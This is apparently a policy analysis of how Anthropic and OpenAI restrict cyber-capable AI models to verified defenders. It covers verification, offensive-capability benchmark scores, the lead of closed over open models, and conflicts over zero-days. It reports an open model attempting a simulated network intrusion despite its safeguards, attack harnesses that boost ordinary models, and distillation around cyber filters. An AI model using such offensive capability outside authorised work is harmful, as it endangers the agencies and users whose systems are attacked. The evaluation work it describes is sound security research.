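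### Can a company tell defenders from attackers?

Restricting access had already failed at least once by May. *Openai daybreak security ai*, on thevergetoday.pages.dev, reports that a few unauthorised parties got access to the first Mythos model while Anthropic was sharing it only through Project Glasswing. The CVP accepts individuals as well as organisations, so thieves have more accounts to target than they did under Glasswing.

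Checking someone's identity and job also can't show what that person will do next month, so the companies combine verification with monitoring. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that security specialists in the CVP accept closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. That exchange may not yet work the same way in GovCloud, where a team may need zero data retention to join.

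Still, verification only has to work well enough for the premise to hold. If Anthropic gave everyone Mythos with the reduced blocks, an attacker wouldn't need to steal a login or invent a security company. Verification probably stops many casual attackers and fewer skilled ones. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have published how many dishonest applicants it catches, or how many it later finds among its approved users, so outsiders can't judge how well verification works.

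Critics also object that a private company decides who counts as a defender. Anthropic sets the criteria, approves applicants, sells them the model and can withdraw it. OpenAI has similar powers. A rejected agency can reapply, but neither company is known to offer an appeal to an outside body.

Government control would also cause problems. Under federal licensing, a state could depend for access on an administration it was suing, and the export directive in June cut off defenders along with everyone else. Competition between companies partly helps, because an agency that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI.

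### How does OpenAI's programme compare?

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, now called Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and exploit development. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan for wide access with Anthropic's restriction of access to a much smaller group. The programmes have become more alike since Anthropic expanded the CVP, but they still give new members quite different models.

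| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's CVP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Blue: individuals and organisations. Red: organisations | Defense Access: individuals and organisations. Higher tiers: organisations |
| What the lowest tier unblocks | Defensive work on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Defensive work on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |
| What higher access adds | Fewer refusals on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | More kinds of attack work on the same models |
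| What US government bodies receive | Approval for Blue once verified, at half price; Red on request at the normal price | The right to apply; no known automatic approval or discount |

OpenAI's offer to government is the more generous of the two. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. On 10 September, OpenAI promised Blue and training to every verified federal, state, local and tribal body in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The agreement runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028.

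But Blue wouldn't help much if an engineer at the benefits office needed a working exploit. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of advanced requests with Blue access, up from 1.5% without it. OpenAI assigns exploit validation to Red, whereas Anthropic's lowest tier covers validating a flaw and includes Mythos. The office would probably find it easier to join OpenAI's programme but get more from Anthropic's.

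OpenAI also has extra terms that require approved government users to do defensive work for an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that the government has validated. Both Daybreak tiers, Blue (GPT-5.6 Sol) and Red (GPT-5.6-Cyber), are available through Bedrock, but it is unclear whether that includes GovCloud. An agency with ITAR data would need to find out before choosing OpenAI.

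### Who has to wait?

In June, when Anthropic was expanding Glasswing to about 200 organisations, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. For most partners, it thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting by the number of people at risk was a sensible way to choose a small group, but it gave a county benefits office low priority.

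The county can apply to the CVP now, but it may lack the required sign-in system or anyone who can build an isolated test copy. The requirements could therefore exclude the governments with the weakest defences, but dropping the requirements would make it easier for criminals to steal access.

A better answer is to supply the security and staff the county lacks, or to give it finished results through a managed service, but someone still has to pay for either. In August, more than a hundred companies and organisations, including Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for faster cyber defence and hands-on help for critical infrastructure. Rob Smith, in CyberScoop's *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), points out that the letter had no deadlines, budgets or measurable targets. He suggests asking the companies what their help would cost a 200-bed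 rural hospital and how many such hospitals have enrolled, and a county could ask the same questions about counties.

US allies have had to wait as well. The June expansion of Glasswing included foreign organisations, and Anthropic said it would expand access much further later. OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes allies (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) on its cyber model in April, but a briefing doesn't let a foreign ministry use the model to search its own code. The November offer is for the US public sector only, and the June export directive targeted foreign nationals.

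Allies benefit when American companies fix shared software. If Mozilla repairs Firefox, a Danish ministry gets the repair in the next update. But a flaw in the ministry's own benefits website stays there until someone searches that site.

### How long does the head start last?

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark was 2 December. Anthropic didn't define "Mythos-class" with a test score, so people may disagree about whether the forecast has come true.

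OpenAI seems to have faced this question early. In early August, it delayed a model called Astra that had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a security model based on Astra. OpenAI rated the new model's cyber abilities Critical, above the High rating it had given GPT-5.6-Cyber.

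Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. No known test compares it directly with Mythos 5.2, but Mozilla had been searching Firefox with Mythos models for months, so these additional finds are strong evidence that GPT-6 Cyber is in the same class.

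OpenAI gave the model only to selected Daybreak Red customers, so its release didn't end the defenders' head start. An equally capable open-weight model would end it, because attackers could run that model without anyone screening their requests.

British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3, released before K3.1 Pro, attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

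The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says AISI had earlier put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Mythos Preview launched in April 2026, so a four-to-seven-month gap would put an open equivalent between August and November. No government is known to have tested whether K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1-Flash matches Mythos Preview. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best closed models, though those models have also improved since April.

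Anthropic's forecast therefore looks about right for the most capable rival, but its claims about "many" companies and unrestricted release remain unproven. The head start over open models may last months longer, or it may already be nearly over.

Some indirect evidence suggests that filters helped to prolong it. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving Kimi K3 by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation. The Decoder notes that Kimi's weak cyber results fit the accusation. Fable blocks most cyber work, so a model trained on its answers would learn less about hacking. If the accusation is true, blocking cyber answers for ordinary users also kept them out of a competitor's training data.

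### Does the US lead in finding flaws?

Booz Allen tracks the competition with its Cyber Weapon Index. Each model controls an attacking computer in a test network and issues its own commands, without special hacking software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) explains that the index is the average of two scores:

- The Vulnerability Research Score measures whether the model can find flaws in compiled software, the form that a computer runs, without seeing the source code.
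- The Kill Chain Attainment Score measures how far the model gets in an attack on a company network, from first entry to full control, with and without a stolen login.

Booz Allen checks network and security logs instead of trusting the model's account of what it did. These were some of the first results, which Booz Allen dates to September.

| Model | Country | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index |
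|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 22 | 50 | 36 |

Only Mythos could complete the attack without a stolen login. Booz Allen expected most of the 18 models it tested to be able to do so within six months.

By 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first among the 30 models in its index and a new Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, seventh. The best Chinese score for attacking the network had risen from 47 to 70 in about two months, while the best US score was 86, so the gap had shrunk from 39 points to 16. Users can run GLM-5.3-Flash on their own computers, where no provider can monitor its use.

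Booz Allen says finding vulnerabilities "remains a clear U.S. advantage in these tests". Brad Medairy repeats the claim in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) as a reason for the government to use cyber models. But in the September scores, the advantage came mostly from Mythos. Kimi K3 was one point behind GPT-5.6 Sol and well ahead of Opus 4.8.

The test behind those scores was also small. It used one program with a planted flaw and one large software library with a real, previously unseen flaw. Booz Allen says models of every kind did well on the planted flaw, which is hard to reconcile with eight of the 18 scoring zero for vulnerability research overall. It also says nine leading models scored zero on the real flaw, then says Anthropic's best models identified it. A US lead is plausible, but these results don't show how large it is across different kinds of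 software.

Booz Allen has a financial interest in the subject because it is a government contractor, and a narrowing American lead is a good reason for agencies to buy more from it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* adds that the firm published the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks.

One of Booz Allen's own findings weakens the case for restriction. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 13, but it rivalled Mythos once Booz Allen added an attack harness, software that connects a model to tools and helps it remember its progress and recover from mistakes. If attackers can get similar results from an ordinary model, keeping Mythos from them gains defenders less time. Booz Allen didn't give a score for Sonnet 5 with the harness. Without it, Sonnet 5 had scored zero for finding flaws, so the harness may have helped it break into a network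 without making it nearly as good as Mythos at finding new vulnerabilities.

### Can defenders make use of the time?

The premise about repairs has the weakest support. By November, open-source maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

Organisations with their own engineers can do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. That was more than ten times the number it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Early access clearly helped Mozilla and everyone who installed the update.

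Most public agencies are less well prepared. CyberScoop also cites a joint report in which three security organisations concluded that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm organisations in the near term because patching was too slow. Giving more people Mythos wouldn't fix slow patching, but delaying access for a team that has engineers available to patch wastes part of its head start.

For any particular flaw, the head start can also end long before attackers have a model like Mythos. Smith cites research by the security company CrowdStrike on attacks in the first half of 2026 that used flaws with a public proof of concept, a working demonstration of how to exploit them. Of these attacks, 88% came within 48 hours of the demonstration's publication. An office that approves patches only on Thursdays could therefore be exposed for most of a week. The 88% is a share of attacks, not the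 share of such flaws that attackers exploit.

### When a defender also works on attacks

A contractor that finds a flaw in widely used software may have a reason to leave it unfixed. Governments pay for zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, because spies and military hackers can use them until someone issues a fix. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, found that the US process for acquiring them favours large contractors and puts a high value on stealth. The US government therefore already relies on companies for some of its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and some of those companies also defend public agencies.

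Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* recommends controlled access for vetted defenders, but it also urges the United States to speed up authorised offensive operations with AI. A firm could hold both defensive access to Mythos and an offensive contract. Its terms of access might forbid using Mythos for the offensive work, but its staff would still remember what they had learned while using the model for defence.

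The programmes' wording can add to the confusion. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* says that Daybreak Red members will be "allowed to go on offense". OpenAI's rules limit them to systems they own or have explicit permission to test, which is different from breaking into a foreign government's network. Anthropic's help page no longer includes its earlier caution about military, intelligence and police suppliers.

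Supporters of offensive work can point out that other countries won't wait. Booz Allen cites reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. That may justify giving US military hackers a capable model under an openly agreed contract, but not through a programme for defenders, because if they keep a zero-day in common software secret, a benefits office that runs the same software is left exposed too.
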